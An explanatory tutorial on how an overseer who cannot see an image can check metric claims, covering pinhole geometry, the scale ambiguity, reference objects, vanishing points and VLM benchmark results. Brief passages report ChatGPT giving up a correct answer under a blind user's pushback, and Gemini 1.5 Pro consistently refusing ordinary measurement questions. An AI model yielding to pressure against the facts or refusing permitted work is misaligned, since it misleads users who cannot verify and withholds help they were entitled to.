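# Checking measurements taken from images and video without seeing them

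## What a picture fixes and what it leaves open

A metric claim is a statement of a physical quantity, such as a length, distance or speed, read from an image or video. Surveyors have made metric claims from photographs since the nineteenth century. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text, now make them for anyone who asks. Often the person or program that has to rely on the number cannot look at the picture and needs other evidence that the number is right.

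Suppose a VLM answers that a sign is 65 cm wide. When asked for evidence, it can draw a box around the sign from pixel column 410 to pixel column 540. The box shows which object the model means, and anyone with the image can confirm that it fits. But it gives only the sign's width in the image, which is 130 pixels. The same box would fit a 26 cm sign closer to the camera or a 1.3 m sign further away, so converting pixels to centimetres requires information that a box doesn't contain.

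### Overseers without the image

The claimant is the model or person that has seen the image and states the number. The overseer is the model or person that must judge the claim without seeing the image.

Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested this situation in *Debating for Better Reasoning*. Two VLMs that disagreed about a question on an image argued over two rounds, and a text-only language model then chose an answer from the transcript and each debater's description of the image. On the disputed questions, the strongest VLM was right 55.0% of the time on its own, and the judge was right 60.5% of the time in that VLM's debates. For the weakest VLM, the figures were 30.7% and 59.3%. So an overseer can gain something from argument alone. However, the questions were yes/no or multiple choice, and the judge was only given cases where the debaters disagreed, so it would never get a case where both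 had the same wrong idea of an object's size.

Blind people are in this position daily. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes the problem as one of verification, because blind and low-vision users cannot independently confirm what an AI system tells them about an image. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched eight blind or visually impaired people use ChatGPT's live video to find an umbrella, a staircase or a bench. Its directions and distances were often wrong, and it repeatedly told participants to check a label or look for a sign themselves. One participant held two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, which ChatGPT had identified correctly, and asked whether the scent wasn't peppermint citrus. ChatGPT switched to the wrong answer and then stuck to it, so asking a system whether it is sure is evidently a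 weak check.

Comparing several answers works better. For *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) collected nine descriptions of each image, three from each of three models. They showed 15 blind and low-vision participants where the descriptions agreed and differed. Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description. The method can only expose errors on which the models differ.

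A claims adjuster who reads "the car stopped 15 m from the wall" in a report with no photograph attached is also an overseer, even if no AI was involved.

### The pinhole relation and the scale ambiguity

The simplest camera is a dark box with a small hole in one side. Light from the two ends of an object passes through the hole in straight lines and forms two similar triangles, one outside the box and one inside. Their proportions are equal, which gives the pinhole relation:

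$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

Here $H$ is the object's real size, measured across the line of sight, and $Z$ is its depth, the distance from the camera along the viewing axis. Both are in metres. The object's size in the image, $h$, is in pixels. The focal length $f$ is the distance from the hole to the image. The equation uses $f$ in pixels, which is that distance divided by the width of one pixel. Cameras with lenses follow the same relation closely once software has corrected the lens's distortion.

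If a camera has $f = 1000$ pixels, a sign that spans 130 pixels has $H/Z = 0.13$, where $H$ is the sign's real size and $Z$ is its distance from the camera. A sign 65 cm wide at 5 m fits this ratio, and so does one 1.3 m wide at 10 m. One equation with two unknowns can't determine either of them. *Single View Metrology*, a set of University of Minnesota lecture slides, gives the same equation and notes that computing the height from it is impossible.

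The rest of the picture doesn't help by itself either. A 4.5 m car seen side-on from 18 m and a 0.25 m model of it seen side-on from 1 m both have $H/Z = 0.25$, so both span 250 pixels. Their wheels and door handles match as well, because every length in the model is 18 times smaller and the camera is 18 times closer. A whole street built at that scale would project to the same pixel positions as the real one, and only side effects such as focus blur or coarse surface texture could reveal the difference. Multiplying every length in the scene and every distance from the camera by the same factor leaves the image geometry unchanged, which is called the scale ambiguity.

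An unknown camera adds a further ambiguity. As *Metric3D* (2023) points out, doubling both the focal length and the distance leaves an object's image size unchanged. In *Zoom In, Scale Out*, Noor and Arifin (2026) tested how this affects metric depth models, which are trained networks that predict the distance in metres from the camera to each pixel. They cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to full size, which increases the effective focal length without changing the scene. For one street photograph at threefold zoom, the median depth predicted by the widely used model Depth Anything V2 for the same points fell from 28.5 m to 7.8 m. When Noor and Arifin gave another model, Depth Pro, the true focal length of each zoomed image, its predictions held steady. This matters to an overseer because the file of a screenshot or cropped photo may still contain the original camera's settings,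 and a calculation that uses them will be off by the zoom factor.

Scale remains a problem in practice, even though pictures usually contain familiar things. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, identified overall scale as a large source of uncertainty in depth prediction. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, ran 11 recent depth architectures, most of them both with and without the true camera settings, on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half its pixels got a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The best configuration failed on 7.7% of images. Of all failures, 78.8% had the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong, and multiplying the depths by a single ideal factor, taken from the ground truth, fixed 98.3%. They illustrate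 the ambiguity with a photograph of a blank wall, which may be 1 m or 5 m away. Familiar objects do seem to help. In pairs of photographs of one table, first empty and then with things on it, 10 of the 11 models had a lower average scale error when the objects were present.

When several models agree on a distance, they may share a bias. In the same study, Jiang and colleagues tested models on four recordings of flat printed patterns and found that 43 of the 44 combinations of model and recording consistently underestimated depth.

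### What each type of claim needs

Two objects at the same depth have the same $f$ and $Z$, so dividing one size by the other cancels both and gives $H_1/H_2 = h_1/h_2$. If the sign faces the camera and is 130 pixels wide and 65 pixels high in the image, the real sign is twice as wide as it is high. This holds for any camera with square pixels and at any distance, so finding proportions at one depth requires no outside fact.

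Any quantity with metres in its unit needs a scale anchor, which is an outside fact that ties pixels to metres, such as a known size, distance or speed, or gravity. An anchor often supplies a scale factor, the real length per pixel. From the pinhole relation, this factor is $H/h = Z/f$, or 0.5 cm per pixel for a sign 5 m from the camera described above. It holds only at one depth and for one orientation, so at 10 m each pixel covers 1 cm instead.

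| Type of claim | Example | What must come from outside the image |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | The sign is twice as wide as it is high | Nothing at one depth and orientation; otherwise the relative depths and the tilt |
| Size | The sign is 65 cm wide | A known size at the same depth, or the depth and the focal length together |
| Distance between objects | The sign is 2 m from the door | A scale factor if both are at one depth; otherwise also their separation in depth |
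| Depth from the camera | The wall is 15 m away | The focal length in pixels and a real size at that depth |
| Speed | The car is doing 54 km/h | A scale factor and the time between frames |
| Acceleration | The cart gains 2 m/s each second | A scale factor and the time between frames, which enters squared |

The entry for depth follows *Metric3Dv2* (2024), which states that calculating an object's distance from one picture requires the focal length, the object's size in the image and its real size. If the object is on the ground, the camera's height and the horizon line (the image line on which all directions parallel to the ground vanish) can replace its real size.

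Measuring motion requires fewer anchors than the table may suggest. For movement at constant depth, a single scale factor converts pixels to metres, pixels per second to metres per second, and pixels per second squared to metres per second squared. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point this out in *QuantiPhy*, a benchmark of more than 3,300 numerical questions about videos. Knowing a ball's diameter is therefore enough to calculate its speed, and knowing its acceleration, such as gravity in free fall, is enough to calculate its diameter. When an object moves towards or away from the camera, the factor changes from frame to frame, and the benchmark also supplies a depth for such scenes.

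An anchor for one quantity may leave another open. *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs just enough of a filmed scene to measure what the question asks for. A metric value may enter only from a stated fact, a convention such as gravity on Earth, a typical size for that class of object, or a fit to the video. The system then marks each quantity as determined if the readings and anchors fix it to within a stated error, and as undetermined otherwise. One example asks for the distance between two billiard balls and gives their diameter. Even with the diameter, the video left the focal length, the camera's height and tilt, and one ball's position along the table open, so the system marked the distance undetermined and returned no measurement.

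### The four parts of a derivation

A derivation is the written series of steps from the image to the number. For the sign, it might read, "The sign spans 130 pixels. The door beside it spans 180 pixels and is 90 cm wide. Both lie flat on one wall that faces the camera, so the sign is 130 × 90 / 180 = 65 cm wide." The door is a reference object, a visible object whose real size someone knows or can look up.

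Every derivation has four parts, even when the claimant leaves some unwritten. Here they are the pixel readings (130 and 180), the scale anchor (the 90 cm door), the geometric assumption (a shared wall facing the camera), and the arithmetic.

The overseer can check all of the arithmetic directly, but only part of the anchor. The overseer can look up whether doors of the stated kind are 90 cm wide, but not whether the object in the picture is such a door. In the pixel readings, the overseer can catch only gross errors, such as a span of 2,400 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Confirming that the sign spans 130 pixels requires seeing the image. The pixel readings are also the only part that the box supports.

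Geometric assumptions are easy to overlook because they often go unstated. An overseer who knows the formula can tell which assumptions it requires and notice when one is missing, but cannot see whether they hold in the scene. If the wall is 5 m away but the sign hangs from a post a metre in front of it, the sign is actually 52 cm wide, even though the readings and arithmetic do not change. The slides from the University of Minnesota include an extreme case, the Ames room, whose slanted walls look rectangular from one viewpoint. Two people of equal height standing in its far corners look like a giant and a dwarf because one corner is much further away than it appears.

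### Two measures of accuracy

Researchers who test models on metric claims need a score that gives some credit for being close. Mean relative accuracy (MRA), in the version that Li and colleagues use, checks an estimate $\hat{y}$ of a true value $y$ against ten tolerances:

$$\mathrm{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in C} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{|y|} < 1-\theta\right), \qquad C = \{0.1, 0.2, \dots, 0.9, 0.95\}$$

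The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $1-\theta$ is the tolerance, which runs from 90% down to 5%. An estimate that is 25% off is within seven of the ten tolerances (90% to 30%) but exceeds the other three (20%, 10% and 5%), so it scores 0.7.

Some papers use a different version of MRA under the same name. *Thinking in Space* (2024), which introduced the measure, set the tolerances from 50% to 5% in steps of five points, and *ReVSI* (2026) still uses them. The estimate that is 25% off scores only 0.5 with these tolerances, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

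A benchmark's MRA is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any single answer. An average of 0.7 can come from answers that are all 25% off or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. On *QuantiPhy*'s validation questions, the final answers from He and colleagues' system averaged 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the strongest competitor. On the 47 of 158 questions where the reconstruction determined the quantity, the system's answers averaged 0.781.

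The factor-of-two rate, a cruder measure, is the share of estimates that fall between half and twice the true value. For a sign 65 cm wide, any estimate from 32.5 cm to 130 cm counts as a success. The rate treats overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas MRA gives 0.4 to an estimate of exactly half the true value and 0 to an estimate of double. *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) used the factor-of-two rate on 271 questions about sizes and distances in photographs. GPT-4o, the best of the four commercial models first tested, succeeded on about 65% of them. In the paper's indoor scenes, it succeeded on 94% of questions about the heights of objects but only 49% of those about horizontal distances between objects.

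That difference is at least consistent with models relying on typical sizes, since most counters are about the same height but the distance between two chairs varies widely. *SpatialRGPT* (2024) reports that language models without access to the image did well on width and height questions, even when answers had to be within 25% of the true value.

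## Proportions and sizes from a reference object

A claimant doesn't need to know how wide signs usually are if the picture also shows something of known size. The ratio method compares the two in four steps:

1. Pick a reference object. On the wall beside the sign is a door 2.03 m high, which is 80 inches, a common door height in the United States.
2. Read both spans in pixels. The door spans 406 pixels from top to bottom and the sign spans 130 pixels from side to side.
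3. Divide the sign's span by the door's, which gives 130 / 406 = 0.32.
4. Multiply by the door's height. The sign is 0.32 × 2.03 = 0.65 m wide.

Dividing 2.03 m by 406 pixels gives a scale factor of 0.005 m per pixel, so 130 pixels again come to 0.65 m. The scale factor is useful for measuring several things on the same wall. The ratio uses only measurements from the image, so it stays the same if the door's assumed height is wrong. If the door turns out to be a British one, 1.98 m high, the overseer can multiply 0.32 by 1.98 and correct the width to 0.63 m without anyone looking at the picture again.

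Both routes assume that the door and the sign are at the same depth. Writing the pinhole relation for each object and dividing one by the other gives the full equation:

$$H_t = H_r \cdot \frac{h_t}{h_r} \cdot \frac{Z_t}{Z_r}$$

The subscript $t$ marks the target (the sign) and $r$ the reference (the door). The ratio method leaves out the last factor, so it is correct only when the two depths are equal. In the earlier case, with the door at 5 m and the sign at 4 m, the factor is 4/5. The sign's true width is 0.65 × 4/5 = 0.52 m, so the claimed 0.65 m is 25% too high. The error depends on the ratio of the depths, so the same one-metre gap causes an error of only about 5% when the door is at 20 m and the sign at 19 m.

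The estimate is also wrong in a known direction, too large if the target is in front of the reference and too small if it is behind. An overseer who learns only that the sign is in front of the door therefore knows that it is less than 0.65 m wide. Calculating the actual width requires the two depths, or at least their ratio, which camera geometry can sometimes supply. For one group of questions, the system of He and colleagues has to use such geometry alone to work out one object's size from the stated size of another.

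### Proportions as claims of their own

The 0.32 from step 3 is itself a claim that the sign is about a third as wide as the door is high. This claim doesn't require a scale anchor, but the unequal depth of the sign and door distorts the ratio by 25%, the same as the width in metres.

Foreshortening also distorts proportions, because a flat object at an angle to the camera looks narrower than it is. If the object is small compared with its distance, turning it by an angle $\theta$ multiplies its apparent width by $\cos\theta$ and leaves its apparent height nearly unchanged. At 30° the factor is 0.87, so a sign that is twice as wide as it is high looks only 1.73 times as wide.

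The door-and-sign calculation is vulnerable to this because it compares a width with a height. If the wall is turned 30° from facing the camera, the door is still about 406 pixels tall, but a sign that spans 130 pixels is about 0.75 m wide. Using the door's width as the reference would avoid most of the error, because both widths shrink by the same factor. Because of effects like these, *GenScale* (2026), a benchmark for the relative size of objects in generated images, grades proportions on a five-point scale instead of comparing pixel spans.

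Radiologists have used the cardiothoracic ratio for about a century. It is the greatest width of the heart on a chest X-ray divided by the greatest inner width of the rib cage. Doctors commonly take a value of 0.5 or more as a sign of an enlarged heart. They can calculate the ratio without knowing how many millimetres a pixel covers, so it works on prints and screens of any size.

However, the two widths need exact end points. In *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio*, Belde, Kettner and colleagues (2025) found eight ways of measuring the ratio in 38 studies. Some draw one line across the heart, while others measure from the midline to each side of the heart and add the two lengths. The studies also differ on the height at which to measure the chest. Five of the methods were described clearly enough to apply, and Belde and colleagues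 used them on X-rays of ten patients. One patient's ratio was 0.44 by one method and 0.52 by another, on opposite sides of the cutoff. A CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, gave 0.52. In a different patient, the method that had matched the scan was the furthest off of the five, giving 0.54 when the scan gave 0.49. A claim of "0.52" without its end points is therefore hard to interpret, even if the claimant read every pixel correctly.

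Unequal depth also affects this ratio. An X-ray image is a shadow cast from a nearly point-like source, so similar triangles apply as they do in a photograph. An object of width $H$ at distance $Z$ from the source casts a shadow of width $DH/Z$ on a plate at distance $D$. In the standard posteroanterior view, the patient's chest is against the plate and the rays enter through the back. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so it is close to the plate and is magnified little. Patients too ill to stand often get an anteroposterior X-ray in bed, with the plate behind them. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains that the ratio is then larger because the heart is further from the plate. According to *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, the source is also closer than the usual 180–200 cm.

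Some invented but plausible distances show how much this can matter. Suppose a heart is actually 48% as wide as the chest. In the standard view, if the widest part of the chest is 168 cm from the source and the heart is 172 cm from it, the image shows a ratio of 0.48 × 168/172 = 0.47. In the bedside view, with the chest at 88 cm and the heart at 84 cm, it shows 0.48 × 88/84 = 0.50, which reaches the cutoff. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* computed the ratio from portable X-rays and, because of this magnification, used it only as an input to a statistical model, not as a diagnosis.

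Even a correct proportion may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, compared the ratio of heart width to chest width with MRI scans of the heart in 309 patients. Observers agreed closely on the ratio, with an agreement coefficient of 0.937 out of 1. But a cutoff of 51% flagged only 79 of the 148 patients with an enlarged left ventricle, along with 36 of the 161 without one. Simkus and colleagues advise against basing clinical decisions on ratios between 45% and 55%. An overseer should treat "the heart is 52% as wide as the chest" and "the heart is enlarged" as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

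VLMs are still poor at reading proportions. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included 60 multiple-choice questions about the relative sizes of objects in videos, with fractions such as 1/3 as answers. GPT-5.2 did best with 43.3%, and the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 35%. The gap is only five questions, so the ranking means little. The low scores are more informative, because GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 81% of the questions about spatial relations such as left and right or near and far. A model that can tell which object is nearer may still misjudge how many times larger one object is than another, which is the comparison the ratio method depends on.

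### Choosing the reference

Any percentage error in the reference object's assumed size causes the same percentage error in the claimed measurement. If a door used as the reference is 4% taller than assumed, the sign measured against it is 4% wider than claimed. Some reference objects vary in size much more than others.

| Reference | Usual size | Variation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
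| A4 sheet | 210 × 297 mm | Under 1% | US Letter paper is 216 × 279 mm |
| Football, size 5 | 21.6–22.3 cm across | ±1.5% | A size 4 ball is about 6% smaller |
| Square ceiling panel | 600 or 610 mm a side | Under 2% between the two | Many panels are rectangles twice as long |
| US lane marking | 3.05 m dash, 9.14 m gap | Depends on the road | German motorways have 6 m dashes |
| Interior door | 1.98–2.13 m high | ±4% | Some houses have doors of 2.44 m |
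| Kitchen counter | 85–95 cm high | ±6% | Bar counters are often over 1 m |
| Adult, standing | 1.5–1.9 m for most | ±12% | The person may be slouching or a teenager |

The first four are manufactured standards. ISO 216 sets the size of A4 paper, and football's Laws of the Game limit the ball's circumference to 68–70 cm. The US manual on traffic signs and markings recommends 10-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps, but allows other lengths in a similar ratio. The ranges for doors, counters and people are only typical values.

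If the claimant has correctly identified a manufactured object of standard size, the size they assume for it is usually right to within a few percent. If they have mistaken it for another product, the claim is off by the whole difference in size between the two. For example, a claimant who mistakes a Letter sheet for A4 and uses its length as the reference will overstate every measurement by 6%.

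Proportions can settle some of these cases. An A4 sheet is 1.41 times as long as it is wide, and a Letter sheet 1.29 times. If a derivation gives the sheet's spans as 283 and 200 pixels, the overseer can divide them to get about 1.41, which matches A4, provided that the sheet faces the camera. This check doesn't work for balls, because balls of all sizes have the same proportions.

Floor tiles come in many sizes, even though they look standardized. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to use them as references and sometimes made large errors. In one picture, GPT-4o used the tiles to estimate the gap between a bin and a stool as 30 cm, when it was 7 cm.

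Objects with loosely standard sizes are more useful in combination. Suppose the claimant can't tell whether the door in the example is 1.98 m tall, 2.44 m tall or somewhere in between. The door spans 406 pixels, so the scale factor could be 4.9 to 6.0 mm per pixel and the sign 63 to 78 cm wide. An adult standing beside the door spans 350 pixels, which gives a scale factor of 4.3 to 5.4 mm per pixel and a sign 56 to 71 cm wide. Only widths from 63 to 71 cm fit both ranges. If the ranges didn't overlap, at least one size, pixel reading or assumption about depth would have to be wrong.

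*UniMetric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for three-dimensional reconstructions from video, which often have the right shape but an unknown scale. A VLM gives a plausible range of heights for each familiar object, which translates into a range of scales. The method then looks for a scale that fits all the ranges, or the best compromise if none does. It uses only objects that stand upright on the ground or another surface and aren't cut off by the edge of the frame.

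To test the idea, Yang and colleagues took the objects' relative heights from existing annotations, so the only errors came from the VLM's ranges. With a single observation of one object, the scale was off by 4.5% to 7.2% on average across four datasets. With up to 50 observations, including repeated views of the same object, the error fell to between 1.1% and 2.2%. On one dataset, going from 20 observations to 50 only reduced it from 2.28% to 2.18%. Averaging removes independent errors, but if a model consistently overestimates people's heights, adding more people doesn't help. Real claims also contain errors in the pixel readings, which this test left out.

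A reference works best when it touches the target or lies on the same flat surface, because the depth factor is then close to 1. It should also face the camera squarely, or at least have a dimension that its angle doesn't affect. For example, a half-open door looks narrower but still shows its full height. A ball's angle hardly matters because it looks nearly the same from every side.

A large reference reduces the effect of reading errors. An error of 3 pixels is 0.7% of the door's 406-pixel span. A football at the same depth of 5 m spans only 44 pixels (with the camera's focal length of 1000 pixels), so the same error is 7% of its span. The door is therefore the better reference in this picture, even though footballs vary less in size. A claimant choosing a reference should consider both the reading error and the variation in the object's real size.

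Alker, Schedl and Stöckl (2025), in *Detection and Measurement of Hailstones with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had four VLMs estimate the largest diameter of hailstones in 474 photographs from Austria, with true values from 2 to 11 cm. The best of them, GPT-4o, had an average error of 0.75 cm when it used a hand as its reference, 1.26 cm with a coin or bottle cap, 1.32 cm with a ruler and 1.73 cm with no clear reference.

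Alker and colleagues suspect that rulers did worse than hands because many of the rulers were tilted. A hand holding a hailstone is at almost the same depth as the stone and is usually large in the picture. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the hailstones' size or distance from the camera, and it included only 24 photographs with coins and 37 with rulers, against 268 with hands. It therefore doesn't show that hands are better references than rulers in general.

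### Do models measure better with a reference?

Liao and colleagues raised this question in 2024 with Q-Spatial Bench, a set of 271 questions. Of these, 170 use images from existing three-dimensional scans of rooms, and annotators measured the distances in the scans. The other 101 use new iPhone photographs, taken indoors and outdoors, and ask only for horizontal distances, which the researchers measured on the spot. They took new photographs because commercial models might already have trained on the public scans.

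GPT-4o sometimes used a reference object without being told to. When asked for the height of a stack of towels on a counter, it assumed the counter was 36 inches high, judged the stack to be a third of that, and answered 12 inches. A second instance of GPT-4o sorted the responses by whether they used a reference object. Answers were within a factor of two of the true value in 83% of the responses that did (45 of 54) and 64% of those that did not (114 of 177). These counts cover 231 responses, 40 fewer than the number of questions.

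The comparison is observational because the researchers did not control when GPT-4o used a reference, and it may have done so mostly on easy questions. Liao and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which models how the odds of success depend on several factors at once, controlling for the true distance and the part of the benchmark each question came from. With these controls, the odds of success were about 2.7 times as high when GPT-4o used a reference. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6, so the effect could be small or very large.

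The raw counts already give an odds ratio of about 2.8, so the two controls hardly changed the result. The regression didn't control for the type of question, even though GPT-4o did nearly twice as well on heights as on horizontal distances. The 19-point gap may partly reflect cases like towels on a counter, which are easy to judge and also right next to an obvious reference.

An experiment by Liao and colleagues is more informative because it holds the questions fixed and changes only the prompt. They wrote two versions of a prompt called SpatialPrompt. The short one tells the model to think step by step and start by finding good reference objects. The long one calls for up to ten objects or parts of typical size, excluding floor tiles and planks, then a plan that starts with a large reference and refines the estimate with smaller ones. The table gives results for the room scans, with the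 short version for the two GPT models and the long version for the two Gemini models.

| Model | Within a factor of two, plain question | With SpatialPrompt | Used a reference, plain question | With SpatialPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.6% | 53.7% | 8% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.0% | 52.7% | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-4V | 28.2% | 54.9% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 72.0% | 31% | 90% |

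The gains averaged about 47, 22, 30 and 2 points across both parts of the benchmark. The 47-point gain, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, is misleading because the model consistently refused to give a measurement when it got the plain question, and the benchmark counted refusals as errors. SpatialPrompt made it answer, but because its score started at almost zero, the gain doesn't show whether its measurements became more accurate. GPT-4V did slightly better on the room scans with the general instruction "Let's think step by step" (56.5%) than with SpatialPrompt, but worse on the new photographs.

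GPT-4o offers the cleanest test because it was already answering the questions without SpatialPrompt. With the prompt, the share of its responses that used a reference rose by 59 points on the room scans. If using a reference raised the success rate by 19 points, the difference found in the observational comparison, GPT-4o's success rate should have risen by about 11 points, but it rose by only 2.6. The long version of the prompt lowered the success rate to 63.3%. Either GPT-4o mostly uses references on questions it would have got right anyway, or the references it finds when instructed are worse than the ones it picks unprompted.

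Accepting answers within a factor of two is very lenient. Liao and colleagues also reported results for a factor of 1.25, which accepts only 52 to 81 cm for a sign 65 cm wide. By this stricter standard, GPT-4o succeeded on 33% of the room-scan questions with the plain question and 36% with SpatialPrompt. On the new photographs, the rates were 23% and 22%. The factor of two has still stayed in use, for example in *SD-VLM* (2025).

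The long version of SpatialPrompt also tells the model not to rely on pixel measurements, so its answers give a reference object and an assumed size, but the model compares the two objects by eye. An overseer can check whether 36 inches is a normal height for a counter and whether a third of 36 is 12. But the model didn't get "a third" from two pixel spans, so there are no spans for anyone to check against the image later.

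The study of hailstones has the same problem with refusals as Q-Spatial Bench. Alker and colleagues compared a direct question with a two-stage prompt that asked first for a reference object and then for the diameter. The two-stage prompt lowered the average error across the four models by 18.6%, but they counted an answer without a number as 0 cm. GPT-4o gave no number for 160 of the 474 photographs with the direct question and for 14 with the two-stage prompt, and its average error fell from 2.04 to 1.12 cm. If the 160 hailstones were of average size, the zeros account for about 1.4 cm of the original 2.04 cm. GPT-4o mini followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, which had refused only 18 times, got slightly worse with the two-stage prompt (1.17 to 1.20 cm), and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had never refused (1.28 to 1.47 cm).

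SpatialPrompt makes the model guess the reference's size, and the two-stage hailstone prompt supplies only typical dimensions, so the assumed size may be wrong in both cases. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that source of error by stating the true measurements of several objects in each question and asking for those of another object in the same indoor picture. Even with correct reference sizes, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, had an MRA of only 37.8 out of 100 on a sample of 400 questions, with tolerances from 50% to 5%. People given the same information scored 76.8.

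Xi and colleagues also trained an open model on 5,000 similar questions, which raised its MRA from 37.0 to 48.6. The number of reference measurements made almost no difference to the trained model's accuracy, which was 47.6 with none, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. The model may have learnt the typical sizes of things in such rooms and used those to answer.

One of its published answers fits this explanation. The question was about the width of a roll of paper towels and gave the length of a nearby cup as 0.126 m. The model's answer mentioned the cup, described the roll as smaller than the keyboard and comparable to a standard desktop object, and estimated 0.2 to 0.3 m. But the model never worked out the ratio of the roll's width to the cup's length, so the cup's length doesn't support the estimate.

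## Heights, distances and depth from camera geometry

When the target and the reference are at different depths, the ratio method also needs the ratio of those depths. Suppose a kiosk door 2.03 m high spans 203 pixels at 10 m from the camera, and a man further along the flat pavement spans 120 pixels at 15 m. Comparing only the pixel spans gives him a height of 1.2 m. Multiplying by 15/10 to correct for depth gives 1.8 m.

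If both objects stand on the same flat ground, you can calculate that ratio from how far their lowest points are below the horizon line, but not from the two spans alone.

### Vanishing points and the horizon line

Parallel lines in a scene, such as the two edges of a straight road, usually converge in a photograph. The point where they would meet is their vanishing point. To see why they share one, take a point at $(X, Y, Z)$, which the pinhole relation places at $x = fX/Z$ and $y = fY/Z$, measured from the image centre. Now start at $(X_0, Y_0, Z_0)$ and move a distance $s$ in the direction $(a, b, c)$. The horizontal image position becomes

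$$x = f\,\frac{X_0 + sa}{Z_0 + sc} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{fa}{c} \quad \text{as } s \text{ grows.}$$

Similarly, $y$ approaches $fb/c$. Neither limit depends on the starting point, so all lines with the same direction approach the same image point. Lines with $c = 0$ run parallel to the image plane and have no finite vanishing point, so those that are parallel in the scene stay parallel in the photograph.

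Each direction along the ground has its own vanishing point, and all of these points lie on the horizon line. Buildings and trees usually hide the place where flat ground would meet the sky, so the claimant has to construct the line:

1. Mark two points on each of two ground lines that are parallel in the scene, such as the edges of a road, and extend the lines until they cross.
2. Do the same for two parallel ground lines in another direction, such as the joints of paving slabs that run across the road.
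3. Draw a straight line through the two crossing points.

If the camera isn't tilted sideways, the horizon is a horizontal row of pixels, and one vanishing point is enough to find it. For example, suppose the left edge of a road passes through column 100, row 950 and column 500, row 750, with rows counted from the top. The right edge passes through column 1500, row 725 and column 1900, row 905. The lines cross at column 1000, row 500, so the horizon is row 500. An overseer who has the four points can repeat this calculation. It assumes that the edges are parallel on the ground, and a road that narrows with distance would put the horizon too low in the picture.

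Vertical edges, such as door frames and the corners of buildings, have a vanishing point too. When the camera points straight ahead, these edges are parallel to the image and don't converge. When it points downwards, they converge towards a point below the horizon, often far outside the picture.

### Heights with a level camera

A level camera has a horizontal viewing axis. Let it be at height $C$ above flat ground. The foot of an object at depth $Z$ is then $C$ metres below the viewing axis, so the pinhole relation places it $y = fC/Z$ pixels below the horizon. The object's own span is $h = fH/Z$. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels both the focal length and the depth:

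$$H = C \cdot \frac{h}{y}$$

The horizon crosses every upright object on the ground at the height of the camera. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the pavement, a man's feet are 100 pixels below the horizon and the top of his head is 20 pixels above it. The 100 pixels between his feet and the horizon represent 1.5 m, so his full height of 120 pixels represents 1.5 × 120 / 100 = 1.8 m.

If nobody knows the camera's height, a reference object on the same ground can supply it. The foot of the kiosk door is 150 pixels below the horizon, so the camera's height is 2.03 × 150 / 203 = 1.5 m. Combining the two calculations gives

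$$H_t = H_r \cdot \frac{h_t}{h_r} \cdot \frac{y_r}{y_t}$$

This is the ratio method's full equation with $y_r/y_t$ in place of $Z_t/Z_r$. Here $y_r/y_t$ is 150/100, which equals the 15/10 that corrected the man's height.

Using a reference also reduces the error from a misplaced horizon. If the claimant places the horizon 5 pixels too high or too low, calculating from a camera height of 1.5 m gives a result between 1.71 and 1.89 m. With the door as reference, the same mistake changes both $y_r$ and $y_t$, and the result stays between 1.77 and 1.83 m.

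The lecture slides from the University of Minnesota use a photograph of two people at different depths, who span about 718 and 480 pixels. Judged by pixels alone, one would be about 50% taller than the other. Using the horizon and one person's height of 1.6 m, the slides calculate the other's height as 1.678 m, close to the true height of 1.7 m.

The formula requires the point where the object meets the ground. If a parked car hides the man's feet, the claimant has to guess which image row they are in. For a sign on a post, the point to use is on the ground directly below the sign, and the calculation gives the height of the sign's top edge above the pavement.

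### The cross-ratio method for tilted cameras

Security cameras usually point downwards, and people tilt their phones. The formula for a level camera is then slightly wrong because the scale changes along an upright object. *Single View Metrology* (Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman, 1999) gives the general method, which also covers tilted cameras.

It uses four points on one line in the image: the object's foot $b$, its top $t$, the point $i$ where the line crosses the horizon, and the vertical vanishing point $v$. On the real vertical line, these correspond to the ground, the object's height $H$, the camera's height $C$ and infinity. Perspective changes the distances between points, and even the ratios of those distances, but it preserves the cross-ratio, which is a ratio of two such ratios. Therefore

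$$\frac{H}{C} = \frac{|bt| \cdot |iv|}{|bi| \cdot |tv|}$$

where $|bt|$ is the distance in pixels from $b$ to $t$, and so on. For a level camera, $v$ is infinitely far away, $|iv|/|tv|$ becomes 1 and the simpler formula returns.

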